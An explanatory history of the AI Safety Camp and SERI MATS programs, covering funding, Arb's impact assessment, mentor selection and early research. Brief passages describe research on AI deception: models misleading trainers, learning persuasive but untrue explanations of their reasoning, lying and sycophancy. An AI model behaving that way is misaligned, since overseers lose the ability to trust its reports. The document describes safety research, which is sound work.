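Donors who knew the camp less well tended to look at what other funders did. Austin Chen made a small donation in the winter of 2024–25 but hesitated to give more, partly because Chen did not favor a pause and partly because other donors seemed reluctant. A manager at Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, confirmed that it had evaluated the camp and declined to fund it. The manager said the organizers' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision, but did not say what had. The only detailed public explanation was Habryka's, but a newcomer could easily conclude that the big funders knew something damning.

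### The camp in 2025 and 2026

According to the appeal for the eleventh edition, $15,000 would fund 10 projects, $40,000 would fund 25, and $70,000 would fund 35 projects and a third organizer. Stipends would bring the total to $300,000. Linsefors stepped down after the 2025 camp because she was tired of organizing. Robert Kralisch, a research lead from 2023, took charge of the research projects.

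SFF then funded the camp again, with much more money. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a 2025 award of $90,000, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations. When AI Safety Camp reported on its progress, it had raised $20,000 toward the match. Donors who gave at least $5,000 could now choose which kind of work to support. The organizers had resisted this earlier because they feared it would split the camp into factions. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for projects to stop or pause AI.

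AI Safety Camp ran its eleventh edition online from January to April 2026. It advertised 27 public projects and expected team members to work ten hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, and the number of stop-or-pause projects doubled to ten. When the organizers invited people to lead projects, they had no money for stipends and said that any money they found would go only to participants in low-income countries.

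In January 2026, while that camp was under way, Ellen asked in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* for at least $20,000 for the next one. With 41 days left, the page showed no pledges, although at least one participant in the current camp later contributed. AI Safety Camp estimated the basic cost of the twelfth edition at up to $126,000, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. With $180,000, it could plan further ahead and look for another organizer. The organizers also said they would examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them.

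## How many new researchers did AI Safety Camp produce?

Former participants such as Lucius Bushnaq credit AI Safety Camp with getting them into the field, but nobody can observe what they would have done without it. The organizers paid Arb Research $10,000 to estimate the camp's effect. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 23 January 2024) estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The organizers quoted that cost the next day in their appeal for donations, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

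The percentage rests mainly on the careers of eight people, and the cost depends heavily on which budget one assumes.

### Why Arb counted people

To decide what to measure, Holton and Yagudin adapted a formula from economic models of growth:

Field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort includes the hours people work, and productivity is the quality of what a researcher produces in a given time. Allocation, usually a number between 0 and 1, describes how well the field matches researchers to projects. These three have limits, but the number of researchers can keep growing. Holton and Yagudin also doubted that such a short program could change anyone's working habits for long. So they counted the people the camp brought into the field rather than judging the quality of their research.

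The better reason for this choice is that the camp is short. In the formula, making everyone 10% more productive does as much good as adding 10% more people. Limits that matter over several decades are not very relevant to a donor deciding whether to fund next year's camp.

They also assumed that more AI safety research is good, that the camp harms neither its participants nor the field, and that established researchers get no benefit from it afterwards. The conflicts at the second camp are one reason to think it may have harmed someone.

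### Eight people out of 101

Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, held between 2020 and 2022. The participants had some time to publish afterward, and all three camps were online, so differences between venues could not affect the results. The camp's published figures for the three camps total only 91 participants, so Arb's list probably included some people the organizers did not count.

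Of the 101, Holton and Yagudin found that 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong, and 48 had a publication. They also found that 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on these subjects before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, excluding the camp project and any work that followed from it.

Some of the 21 were already researchers in AI or a related field. Holton and Yagudin excluded them, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They thought Fabien Roger, who had gone on to the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was typical of the eight. They considered Alex Mallen, then at the open AI research group EleutherAI, the most influential. They were more cautious about Rai Pokorny, who left a software job at Google and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, because the camp had probably played a smaller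 part in that move.

Arb also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four respondents (16.7%) called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, the share would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

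But 1.6% is hard to reconcile with the tracking. If Holton and Yagudin were right about all eight people, the rate would be at least 3.2%, even if the camp converted nobody in its other editions. They also wrote in one place that five respondents, not four, had called the camp pivotal, but this would raise the lowest estimate only to 2%.

Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and estimated, with 70% confidence, a rate of 5–10% for a camp run in the same way. That confidence is too high, because even if all eight owed their careers to the camp, chance differences between groups of participants would give a 70% range of about 5% to 11%. Holton's range is no wider, so it leaves almost no room for the possibility that some of the eight would have become researchers anyway.

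### What each new researcher cost

The costs came from the organizers' plans for future camps, published a month earlier in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*. The cheaper plan, at $58,000, would pay two organizers $7,000 a month each for four months and spend $2,000 on software. Participants would receive nothing, and the organizers would give teams little support once their projects started. The full plan, at $313,000, would employ three organizers for six months and provide $185,000 in stipends.

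Holton and Yagudin used a budget range of $60,000 to $300,000 and assumed about 100 participants at either end. The camp would produce five new researchers at a rate of 5% and ten at 10%. The table gives their four results, plus the results of the same method at the lowest and highest rates that can be taken from their data.

| Share of participants who become new researchers | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
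|---|---|---|
| 1.6%: the survey, if no non-respondent was converted | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8%: everyone who first published after the camp | $2,900 | $14,400 |

The summary gives only the two middle results, $12,000 (small budget, low rate) and $30,000 (large budget, high rate). Pairing them this way would make sense if stipends and extra support doubled the share of participants who became researchers, but Holton and Yagudin had no data on that. Neither the summary nor the organizers' appeal gives the full range of $6,000 to $60,000.

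The assumption of 100 participants was also too low for the full plan, in which the organizers expected 120 team members and 40 research leads. If we count only team members, as Arb did, the cost per new researcher falls to between $26,000 and $52,000. On the $58,000 budget, a camp the size of the 2024 one, which had 159 participants, would cost $3,600 to $7,300 per new researcher, but only if the same share of participants became researchers when each team got less attention.

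The 2020 camp, one of the three that Arb tracked, cost $465 per participant. If 7.9% of participants became new researchers, that comes to about $5,900 per new researcher, excluding any salaries for organizers.

### The comparison with training grants

Holton and Yagudin had no comparable figures for programs like MATS, so they used the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund. Its "upskilling" grants, which pay people to learn skills for AI safety work, averaged $53,000 a year. Holton and Yagudin argued that even if every such grant had created a researcher who would otherwise have failed, the camp's cost per new researcher was similar or lower. This holds for the range in their summary, but their most pessimistic estimate, $60,000, is slightly higher.

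They called the comparison difficult because the camp usually reaches people at an earlier stage than these grants do. Someone who leaves the camp wanting to do research may still need a year of funded training, so a funder cannot save money by supporting only the cheaper stage.

Holton and Yagudin also compared paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year with creating a new one for about $40,000. They did not explain how they arrived at the $40,000 estimate, which is higher than either figure in their summary. Holton guessed that creating new researchers was the better use of money, particularly because universities, companies or governments might pay for their later work. If nonprofit funders had to pay instead, and the field lacked money, the camp would mainly produce more applicants for the same grants. Holton and Yagudin could not tell whether the field had a greater shortage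 of money or people.

Ryan Kidd of MATS called this a false equivalence in a comment on the assessment, because funders cannot support good researchers whom nobody has trained. He thought the field lacked training and mentors more than money. Holton agreed that programs at different stages complement one another and hoped to work out how a funder should divide money between them. Linsefors doubted that the stages were so clear. She said people arrived at the camp with very different amounts of experience, and one research lead from 2023 returned in 2024 as an ordinary team member.

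### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone who starts publishing afterwards might have done so without it. They had no comparison group to show how often this happens. Many participants were at an age when people start to publish, and SERI MATS and other programs that opened during the same years gave participants other ways into the field.

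Removing experienced researchers was a sensible way to deal with this, but it could make the count too low or too high. It would exclude a machine learning researcher who turned to alignment because of the camp, and might still include a student who had already decided on a career in alignment.

A first publication is also only a rough sign of a new career. Some people publish once and leave, and Arb accepted publications on AI in general, so a paper on ordinary machine learning would count. But the 2022 camp had ended only about 18 months before the assessment, so some participants may not have had time to publish, and some people in the field do work they never publish. It is unclear whether the overcounting or the undercounting is larger.

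The survey avoids the problem with publications, but it relies on respondents' guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Holton had expected almost everyone to be on the way into the field already, and was surprised by how many said they owed their position to the camp. Their answers are some evidence that the camp made a difference. Another eight said it had only nudged them, which suggests that respondents weren't simply trying to praise it.

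Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, attended the camp and benefited mainly from social encouragement and less uncertainty about whether to do research, which Leech called a "hero licence". This is close to the sense of permission that Aird thought some people lacked. Leech guessed that perhaps a quarter of the other participants at the same camp needed it too, and that an in-person camp would be about 20 times better at providing it. If that is even partly right, three online camps are a poor guide to how much the in-person camps in Gran Canaria and Madrid helped people.

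### People who joined sooner

The assessment counted only people who would never have joined the field without the camp. Ariel Gil thought finding a full-time job would have taken a year longer without it, but Arb's main estimate could count someone like Gil only as a whole new researcher or not at all.

Kidd said that MATS thought much of its own effect came from helping people become competent researchers faster. If the same is true of AI Safety Camp, Arb may have missed some of the camp's value. If each of the eight survey respondents whom the camp had nudged gained one year of a ten-year career, together they would have gained eight years, or slightly less than one additional researcher's career. This would not change Arb's result much, but it would matter more if speeding people up were the camp's main effect.

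Credit is also hard to divide when someone attends several programs. One former participant, who posts as jacquesthibs, left a job and spent four months training and working on a camp project. During that time, jacquesthibs also joined EleutherAI's online community, where the project's mentors spent a lot of time, and took an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. jacquesthibs then attended two rounds of MATS, followed by about a year of independent research on a grant.

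Each of those programs could reasonably claim to have helped produce this researcher, but if each counted a whole person, their combined total would exceed the actual number of researchers. Arb's cost estimates include only the camp's spending, not later grants and training or participants' time. Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it did its own part. Linsefors rejected the idea that programs had fixed roles and preferred to ask people which programs had helped them. She said Arb would report their answers later.

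Kidd also pointed out that some MATS alumni credited AI Safety Camp with helping them learn to lead research, which Kidd considered the scarcest skill in the field. Arb had left this out. Holton called it a good idea for a follow-up and said Arb had treated effects as negligible when it could not measure or model them well.

### One rate for very different camps

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought it was probably a mistake to evaluate all the camps as one program, because their formats, leaders and participants differed so much. Holton replied that Arb had shared this concern and therefore trusted the tracking data more. Leech added that the main estimates already relied on the online camps alone, and that Arb could have emphasized more how poorly these estimates were likely to generalize.

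The three online camps also differed from each other, because established researchers proposed the projects only in 2022. About half of the participants across the three camps attended that year. Holton and Yagudin did not report results by year, so it is impossible to tell whether the established researchers made a difference.

The research-lead model began in 2023, after all three of these camps, so Holton and Yagudin applied a rate from two older formats to budgets for a third. Habryka distrusted the camp's earlier record because the format had changed. Holton said it would be interesting to repeat the analysis on the large 2023 camp.

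### Arb's ties to the camp

Arb disclosed in the assessment that its two directors, Yagudin and Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Ellen replied to critics that Leech had deliberately stood back and put Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge. The organizers had also told Arb that they wanted neutral research. Ellen still thought there was enough reason to take the assessment "with a grain of salt", and invited people to look for unsound premises.

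Yagudin was one of its two authors, however, and Yagudin, Leech, Linsefors and Ellen could all comment on a draft. Leech, then a doctoral student in AI at the University of Bristol, was also one of the survey respondents who had called the camp pivotal, and Holton and Yagudin named Leech as a typical researcher in that group. Holton said in the comments that Arb was interested in doing more assessments of this kind, so the firm had a reason to seem easy to work with.

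These ties matter most where Holton and Yagudin had to use their judgment, in reducing the 21 people to eight and in choosing which costs to put in the summary. They also published the lower figures and a list of weaknesses in their method, so a skeptical reader can work out a much less flattering result. But they did not name all eight people or explain each decision, which makes the most important step hard to check.

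### A few people may matter most

Thomas Kwa, who had counted the camp's papers, objected in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the number of researchers was the wrong measure. A few people produce most of the valuable work in a field, so Kwa wanted to know the total value of participants' later work. If one of Arb's eight people does more useful work than the other seven together, the camp's value depends largely on whether that person needed the camp.

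Linsefors agreed that this was important, and said it would count heavily against the camp if it had no very successful alumni. It does have some, and Arb considered Bushnaq the most influential of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Linsefors was less sure whether these people would have succeeded anyway. Bushnaq also thought Arb's measure was not great and that an assessment commissioned by someone else would be better evidence, but wondered who would have paid for one.

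Holton's estimate of the value of each new researcher depends heavily on its assumptions. A commenter had pointed to a model from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that measures the cost-effectiveness of programs in quality-adjusted years of research. Holton supposed that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would do ten such years of work, so $1 million would fund 333 years.

Joel Becker replied that this was much too optimistic by the model's own rules. The model reduces the value of work by 20% for each year one has to wait for it, so even an endless career is worth only five years of research done now. It also values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. Holton then cut the ten years to about 4.5, assumed that half of the new researchers would become scientists, and ignored the engineers:

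333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 years of research per $1 million

Holton added that a three-year delay before people started work would halve the estimate again. It had fallen to about a ninth of its original value in a few hours, with no new information about the camp.

### Later evidence

Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much it had mattered to them, and expected the results in a second report. The next two annual appeals do not mention such a report or give a new estimate of the camp's counterfactual effect.

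In the appeal for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp instead counted 43 jobs in AI safety taken by alumni and 10 organizations they had founded. About 410 people had attended the first nine editions, so there was roughly one known job for every ten participants. This ratio is close to the upper end of Arb's range but measures something different, because the 43 jobs include some in campaigning and some of the people who took them would have found work in the field without the camp. The organizers also miss some alumni. When Ellen went through alumni's LinkedIn profiles, he found six people at Apollo Research, including both founders, and had previously overlooked several of the six.

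AI Safety Camp published a list of what each project in its tenth edition had produced and reported that some participants had received grants or moved into full-time work. Its 2026 appeal refers donors to lists like this one. The lists are useful for judging the research, which Arb did not attempt, but they cannot show what the participants would have done without the camp. In the other survey that the organizers like to cite, by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan, the camp had the highest average rating for usefulness among resources for people interested in alignment, but that survey cannot show what participants would have done otherwise either.

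The organizers could get better evidence from the people they turn away. More than 180 people applied in 2022 without taking part, and Arb could have looked up their later careers in the same way. Accepted applicants were probably stronger to begin with, so a simple comparison would overstate the camp's effect. To avoid this bias, the research lead could draw lots when two applicants seem equally suitable for the last place on a team. After a few editions, the organizers could compare the careers of the winners and losers.

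## How did SERI MATS select newcomers and pair them with mentors?

From late 2021, established researchers at SERI MATS chose which newcomers to mentor. Each had time for only a few, so the organizers cared a great deal about selection and accepted that they would turn good people away. Starting in 2023, AI Safety Camp similarly let its research leads choose their own teams.

### A trial with one mentor

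Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang founded the program at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative to get more people working on alignment theory. At first they had one mentor, Evan Hubinger, and no open applications. They asked discussion leaders on the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals to recommend promising participants, then interviewed the people recommended.

Fourteen people started the trial, which paid them for ten hours a week over six weeks. They worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then signed up for one piece of research from Hubinger's selection, usually an Alignment Forum post, and wrote a distillation of it. A distillation rewrites the original clearly and also extends it. In December 2021 the organizers published the distillations and asked readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger alone decided who went on. Those who passed could spend two months on a problem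 from Hubinger's list of open questions, alone or in a team. If Hubinger thought their research was good, the organizers hoped to support them for longer.

A mentor can judge a distillation quickly, and Hubinger already knew the originals, so he would easily notice mistakes. The exercise also left everyone with a piece of public writing that could help them get a grant even if they failed. But it mainly tests whether someone can understand and explain an idea, which a person can do well without having many ideas of their own.

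Relying on recommendations was a more serious limitation. The organizers wanted to help people without a network, but their first intake came entirely from people whom a discussion leader already knew and thought well of.

Five people reached the research stage, and some of the other nine may have left by choice. Ryan Kidd, one of the five, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the trial was pretty informal. Kidd had a doctorate in physics and had run an effective altruism group at his university in Australia. He visited Berkeley during the trial and gave the organizers so many suggestions that they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang left to help start the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop stayed for one more program. Kidd has run MATS with Christian Smith ever since.

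### The summer of 2022

Anyone could apply to the second round. The organizers announced six mentors in late April: Hubinger, John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Alex Gray, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The organizers were looking for people who knew roughly as much as the introductory course taught, had done technical research in a field such as physics or neuroscience, and were strongly motivated to work on alignment.

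Each mentor wrote questions for applicants, and the answers were meant to be enough for that mentor to decide whom to take. People could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. Applicants therefore competed for a place with a particular mentor, and someone whom one mentor rejected might still suit another.

According to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, successful applicants would go through three stages:

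1. From 6 June to 1 July they would study a research agenda online for about ten hours a week, through readings and group discussions.
2. From 4 to 15 July they would work with a mentor on a "research sprint", to find out whether the two suited each other.
3. If that went well, they would spend 25 July to 16 September doing research in Berkeley, sharing housing and offices with the other participants.

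Participants received $6,000 for completing the first two stages and $16,000 at the end of the third. Both payments come to $50 an hour, assuming a 40-hour week in the sprint and in Berkeley. The program also covered accommodation, office space and other expenses. This helped some people who would otherwise have been kept out by lack of money, but the larger payment was due only in mid-September, so a participant paying rent at home would have needed savings until then. Mentors could recommend promising people for further funding afterwards.

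Some participants wrote distillations again. On 18 July, the Monday after the sprint, one posted a distillation of Hubinger's "training stories", a way of explaining why a proposed training method should produce a safe AI system.

According to MATS's *summer 2022* page, 31 people took part under seven mentors, an average of between four and five per mentor. The seventh mentor, Mark Xu, was not in the original announcement.

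### Why the mentors did the choosing

The organizers believed that working one to one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that it was better for many people than a reading list alone. A weak participant would use up scarce mentor time, so the organizers would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

The SERI MATS organizers called the program "mentor-centered". Mentors could ask for changes to its structure and leave whenever they liked, and participants might also be useful to them as research assistants. These concessions make sense given how hard the organizers of the first AI Safety Camp had found it to recruit advisers.

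The preference for rejecting people is reasonable if there are more strong applicants than places, as there seem to have been. But it greatly harms rejected applicants and hardly affects the program, since nobody sees the research they would have done. It also relies on mentors judging applicants accurately. In 2022 the organizers extended the deadline to 22 May and promised decisions by 27 May, which left mentors five days to assess the last applications.

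The rule was still in place a year later. Juan Gil, Christian Smith and colleagues at MATS reported that 461 people applied to the summer 2023 program and 69 (about 15%) got in. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%, and one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the required standard. Gil and colleagues acknowledged that hard questions discouraged some promising people from applying. They accepted this because they expected a few exceptional participants to account for most of the program's impact, and they wanted a test that could distinguish exceptional applicants from good ones.

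They still described mentor time as the main bottleneck. But in the same account they said a funding shortage had limited the number of participants that summer, so they gave some mentors fewer people than those mentors were willing to take. At least in 2023, then, more money would have let the program accept more people without finding new mentors.

Kidd told Haimes that MATS had always picked the people it could turn into research leaders fastest, rather than those for whom the program would make the largest difference. He expects these leaders to supervise others, which would ease the shortage of mentors. Someone who needs a patient supervisor for a year or two while they learn the basics would be at a disadvantage under this policy, even if they might gain a lot from a place.

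In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), Kidd described some barriers to entry as deliberate. The program paid much less than most participants could have earned as interns in industry, and its application required serious thought about AI safety. Kidd wanted to deter people who mainly wanted a career in AI and might go on to make AI systems more capable. The median participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. The organizers had wanted to help capable people whom mundane barriers kept out, but many of those they admitted already had the support of a university department.

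### Starting on someone else's agenda

For the first few months, the organizers generally preferred participants to work on their mentor's agenda. They hoped participants would later develop original agendas and become mentors. A newcomer who joins an existing agenda gets a research question that an expert already considers worth asking, which teams at the early AI Safety Camps often lacked. The newcomer may also adopt the expert's assumptions, and Shimi started Refine partly because he worried about this.

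Participants moved toward independence at different paces. In a survey of the summer 2023 group, about a quarter said they had total creative control over their research direction, and another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor. The rest were somewhere in between. Kidd encouraged participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor saw the problem without assuming the mentor was right. Halfway through the program, they also had to write a research plan explaining which danger from AI they were addressing and how their project would help.

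The organizers wanted to support many agendas because the field had no agreed framework, and nobody could say which approach would work. In their phrase, this would "decorrelate failure". Suppose that each of seven agendas has a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

But if all seven depend on the same doubtful assumption, they are likely to fail together, and supporting seven is not much better than supporting one. The benefit depends on both the number of mentors and how different their ideas are.

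Kidd chose the mentors for summer 2022. He told Haimes that most were people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time at the Berkeley offices where he worked. Mentors chosen this way are unlikely to offer seven independent approaches, and Kidd later thought the method "very arbitrary".

### The risk of losing a summer

On 7 May 2022 a reader called electroswing commented under *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that participants would start in June without knowing whether they would have anything to do after mid-July. A driven undergraduate with another summer offer might therefore not apply. The organizers had named low risk tolerance as one of the barriers they could remove, but staged admission would discourage applicants who had it.

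electroswing compared the program to a doctoral program that admits each student to one laboratory. A student who turns out to be a bad fit has to scramble for another place. Other doctoral programs admit a whole group and let the students rotate between laboratories before they settle in one. SERI MATS could do the same by replacing its single two-week sprint with two or three shorter ones under different mentors. A participant would then have to disappoint every one of those mentors before losing their place.

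The comment also gave three conditions for the existing plan to be good enough: more than 90% of participants continue after the sprint, the projects are so different that hardly anyone suits two of them, and a two-week sprint is much more valuable than a one-week sprint. electroswing doubted the second and third.

Rotating participants among mentors would have been awkward for a program built around its mentors' time. With 31 participants and seven mentors, each mentor had four or five people to get to know during the sprint. Three rotations would have raised that to about 13, with less than a week for each person. Mentors would also have had to supervise people whose answers they had never read, or had read and rejected.

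electroswing's other suggestion was cheaper. The organizers could promise anyone who failed to match with a mentor some other paid work, such as distilling AI safety research. That would have needed very little of the mentors' time, and the trial had already shown that newcomers could do it.

The $6,000 payment reduced the risk, because someone who had to leave in July would still have earned something. But applicants had little more than a week to rearrange their summer before the reading began on 6 June. One complained in the comments that 27 May had passed without any news, then added that an acceptance letter had just arrived. Many internships would have needed an answer long before then.

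By 2023 the risk was much smaller for most people. Of the 69 participants who started that summer's training, 60 (87%) went on to the research stage. That was slightly below electroswing's threshold, but only two mentors had held a second round of selection, so participants with any other mentor could be fairly confident of staying for the summer. Some also changed mentors during the program when their interests diverged, which gave them part of the benefit of rotation.

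### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, which later turned down AI Safety Camp, supported SERI MATS from the beginning. Most of its money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handles finances and logistics for university groups. The early grants were:

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | First program |
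| February 2022 | LTFF | Oliver Zhang | $3,600 | Running the program with Hubinger |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | LTFF | Victor Warlop | $316,000 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | LTFF | Victor Warlop | $27,000 | Past work managing the first two rounds |
| October 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | Extension in London |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
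| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |

The amounts for the trial cohort and the summer 2022 cohort come from separate Open Philanthropy grant pages. The London grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022), paid for office space and operations support so that people who had started in Berkeley could continue their research. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the two largest awards in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022) and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022).

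*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the LTFF's grants and explains the $316,000 grant. When SERI MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research. Many found mentors informally, by sending cold emails or meeting someone at a conference. The fund's evaluator thought the program had substantially increased the number of mentored positions, and was puzzled that more organizations did not run their own large internship programs. The likely reason was that SERI MATS was better at looking after people, for example by finding them housing. The disadvantage was that SERI MATS participants had no obvious next step, whereas an intern may move into a job with a manager at the same organization. The evaluator wrote this about a year after the grant was awarded, so some of it is hindsight.

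For the second cohort, the two main grants come to about $43,000 per participant, roughly half of it for the stipend. That is more than 20 times AI Safety Camp's full 2024 budget per participant, but SERI MATS paid people to work full-time in Berkeley. For the third cohort, the November grants alone come to about $62,000 per participant, although some of that money may have paid for extensions.

Open Philanthropy provided about 94% of the money in the table. It also supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, so the LTFF was not a fully separate source. Relying on one donor helped MATS when FTX collapsed that autumn. Kidd told Haimes that MATS never took money from FTX, so unlike AI Safety Camp, it was not left with frozen grants.

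### Seventeen mentors

The grants for the third cohort let the program almost double in size. The organizers listed 17 mentors for winter 2022–23. Only four of them, Hubinger, Wentworth, Barnes and Armstrong, had been among the six announced for the summer. The others included Neel Nanda, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna and Vanessa Kosoy. According to MATS's *winter 2023* page, the cohort had 58 participants.

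The structure stayed much the same, with six weeks online, now at 10 to 20 hours a week, followed by two months in Berkeley. Mentors would meet participants for one or two hours a week. The organizers still let each mentor set the application questions, some of which were very hard. Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's group let applicants choose between a set of three problems and a single problem, which was to solve alignment under simplified assumptions. Applicants could now also propose their own research, unconnected to any mentor's agenda, but the organizers warned that they would probably be more selective about these proposals.

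The organizers also hired staff, called Scholar Support, to help participants plan their research, solve problems and work more productively. This saved mentors time. Selection by mentors also made it hard for participants to tell a mentor that their project was going badly, because the mentor decided whether they could continue and might later write them a reference. Scholar Support addressed this by not sharing what participants said with anyone who evaluated them.

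When he needed to find more mentors, Kidd worried that choosing the wrong ones could push the whole field in a bad direction. He asked a list of people whose judgment he trusted which researchers the program should work with, and later asked them to assess the researchers who applied. Kidd calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisers help choose mentors and mentors choose participants. The advisers' role may have grown gradually. Gil and colleagues wrote that in summer 2023, MATS's executives reviewed prospective mentors, considering how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk, what the field might learn from it, and what the mentors would do without the program.

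Kidd also told Haimes that he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions and reproduce the process, partly by consulting the same experts. Haimes thought it might be a warning sign if a program chose its mentors to suit its main funder, but Kidd denied that MATS did so. He said that MATS had not consulted the funder about its choice of mentors for at least two and a half years, but that early on the two had discussed at length what kinds of research Open Philanthropy wanted to support. Those discussions probably had some effect on the choice of mentors in 2022, when one donor was paying for nearly everything. If both organizations use the same experts, a researcher whom those experts underrate may also struggle to get either a grant or a place as a mentor.

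### Experiments in a program founded for theory

Warlop and Zhang had not intended the program for experiments. But each mentor chose participants and set their initial direction, so the program's research changed whenever its mentors changed, and it could shift from theory to experiments without anyone deciding that it should.

Some members of the second cohort had already run experiments. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found odd strings of text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT language models behave strangely and sometimes insult the user. Bilal Chughtai analyzed small neural networks to see whether different ones learned the same method for a mathematical task. The networks used the same general family of methods, but the details varied.

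In the winter cohort, Wes Gurnee worked under Nanda on how language models represent features of a text, according to MATS's profile *Wes Gurnee*. Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect a feature from the activity of a few of a model's neurons, varying how many each classifier could use. If one neuron was enough, it was probably closely tied to that feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent many features through combinations of neurons, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed to specialize in a single, more abstract feature.

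The cohort's research was very different from distilling an Alignment Forum post. Seven of the eight papers that MATS lists for the cohort are mainly experimental, including studies of how to detect when language models lie and why AI assistants tell users what they want to hear. The eighth is mathematical and is about how to reward a forecaster for honesty when the forecast can change what happens. The shift toward experiments is probably smaller than the list suggests, because people working on theory often publish forum posts instead of papers.

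In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said that many people who came to alignment through theoretical arguments made the crucial mistake of building elegant hypotheses around toy models and never checking whether they held in real language models. Nanda's own field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the algorithms that a trained network has learned by examining its internal parts. Nanda did not object to toy models as such, and pointed out that researchers had found one common mechanism in a tiny model before finding it in much larger ones.

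Nanda mentored nine people at once through SERI MATS, when the average that winter was between three and four per mentor. Doing experiments may have made this easier, because participants could learn from a failed one without waiting for the next meeting.

In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects tested AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior, or demonstrated such behavior, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. By then the organizers had changed the program's full name from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

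## What did the early SERI MATS cohorts show?

Evan Hubinger chose every text that participants in the 2021 trial could distill, so most of their posts stayed close to his interests, such as how an AI system might mislead the people training it. The summer 2022 cohort had more mentors and more freedom, and at least one member began a line of research that others took up. In later surveys, most alumni who answered were still in the field, but the surveys are much weaker evidence of how many would have been there without the program.

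### Explaining other people's ideas

*Introduction to inaccessible information*, one of the trial's distillations, explains a concept of Paul Christiano's. Information is inaccessible if a model has it but people can't reliably get it out. Suppose a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream because he refuses it every third day. A person judging the model's explanations might be more convinced by the explanation that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold. If that person rewards convincing explanations, training may teach the model to give those instead of true ones.

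The writer also applied the idea to a new project at MIRI, which planned to train a model on human explanations of the choices made in running a text adventure game, and warned that such a model might learn to write plausible fiction about its own reasoning. This usefully extended Christiano's work but offered no new way to get the information out of the model.

Another participant explained experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike on whether a learning system will give up reward now to make its future situation easier. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in the current round but loses it a full point in the next, so an agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect. A basic learner did, but when the researchers trained many agents in parallel and frequently replaced the worst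 with copies of the best, agents often learned to cooperate, although they had not been set to maximize reward from later rounds.

The participant also calculated that if the agent defects with probability *p*, its average reward in the long run is −*p*/2, so equal reductions in *p* raise the reward equally. The participant guessed that most agents would end up cooperating either nearly always or hardly ever. The post noted that someone should check this by experiment.

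The distillations also brought newcomers feedback from the people whose work they explained. One of the researchers behind the prisoner's dilemma experiment answered a reader's question. John Wentworth corrected a distillation of his natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of minds will summarize the world with the same concepts. The post had reported a probability of about 70% that AI systems would learn a simple representation of human values, but Wentworth had meant the things that people care about and was less sure about the values themselves.

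Explaining an agenda is easier than testing it. *Natural Abstractions* is a later, more ambitious distillation of Wentworth's work by other researchers. It added formal proofs of several results and criticized his agenda's progress and methods.

### A new direction from summer 2022

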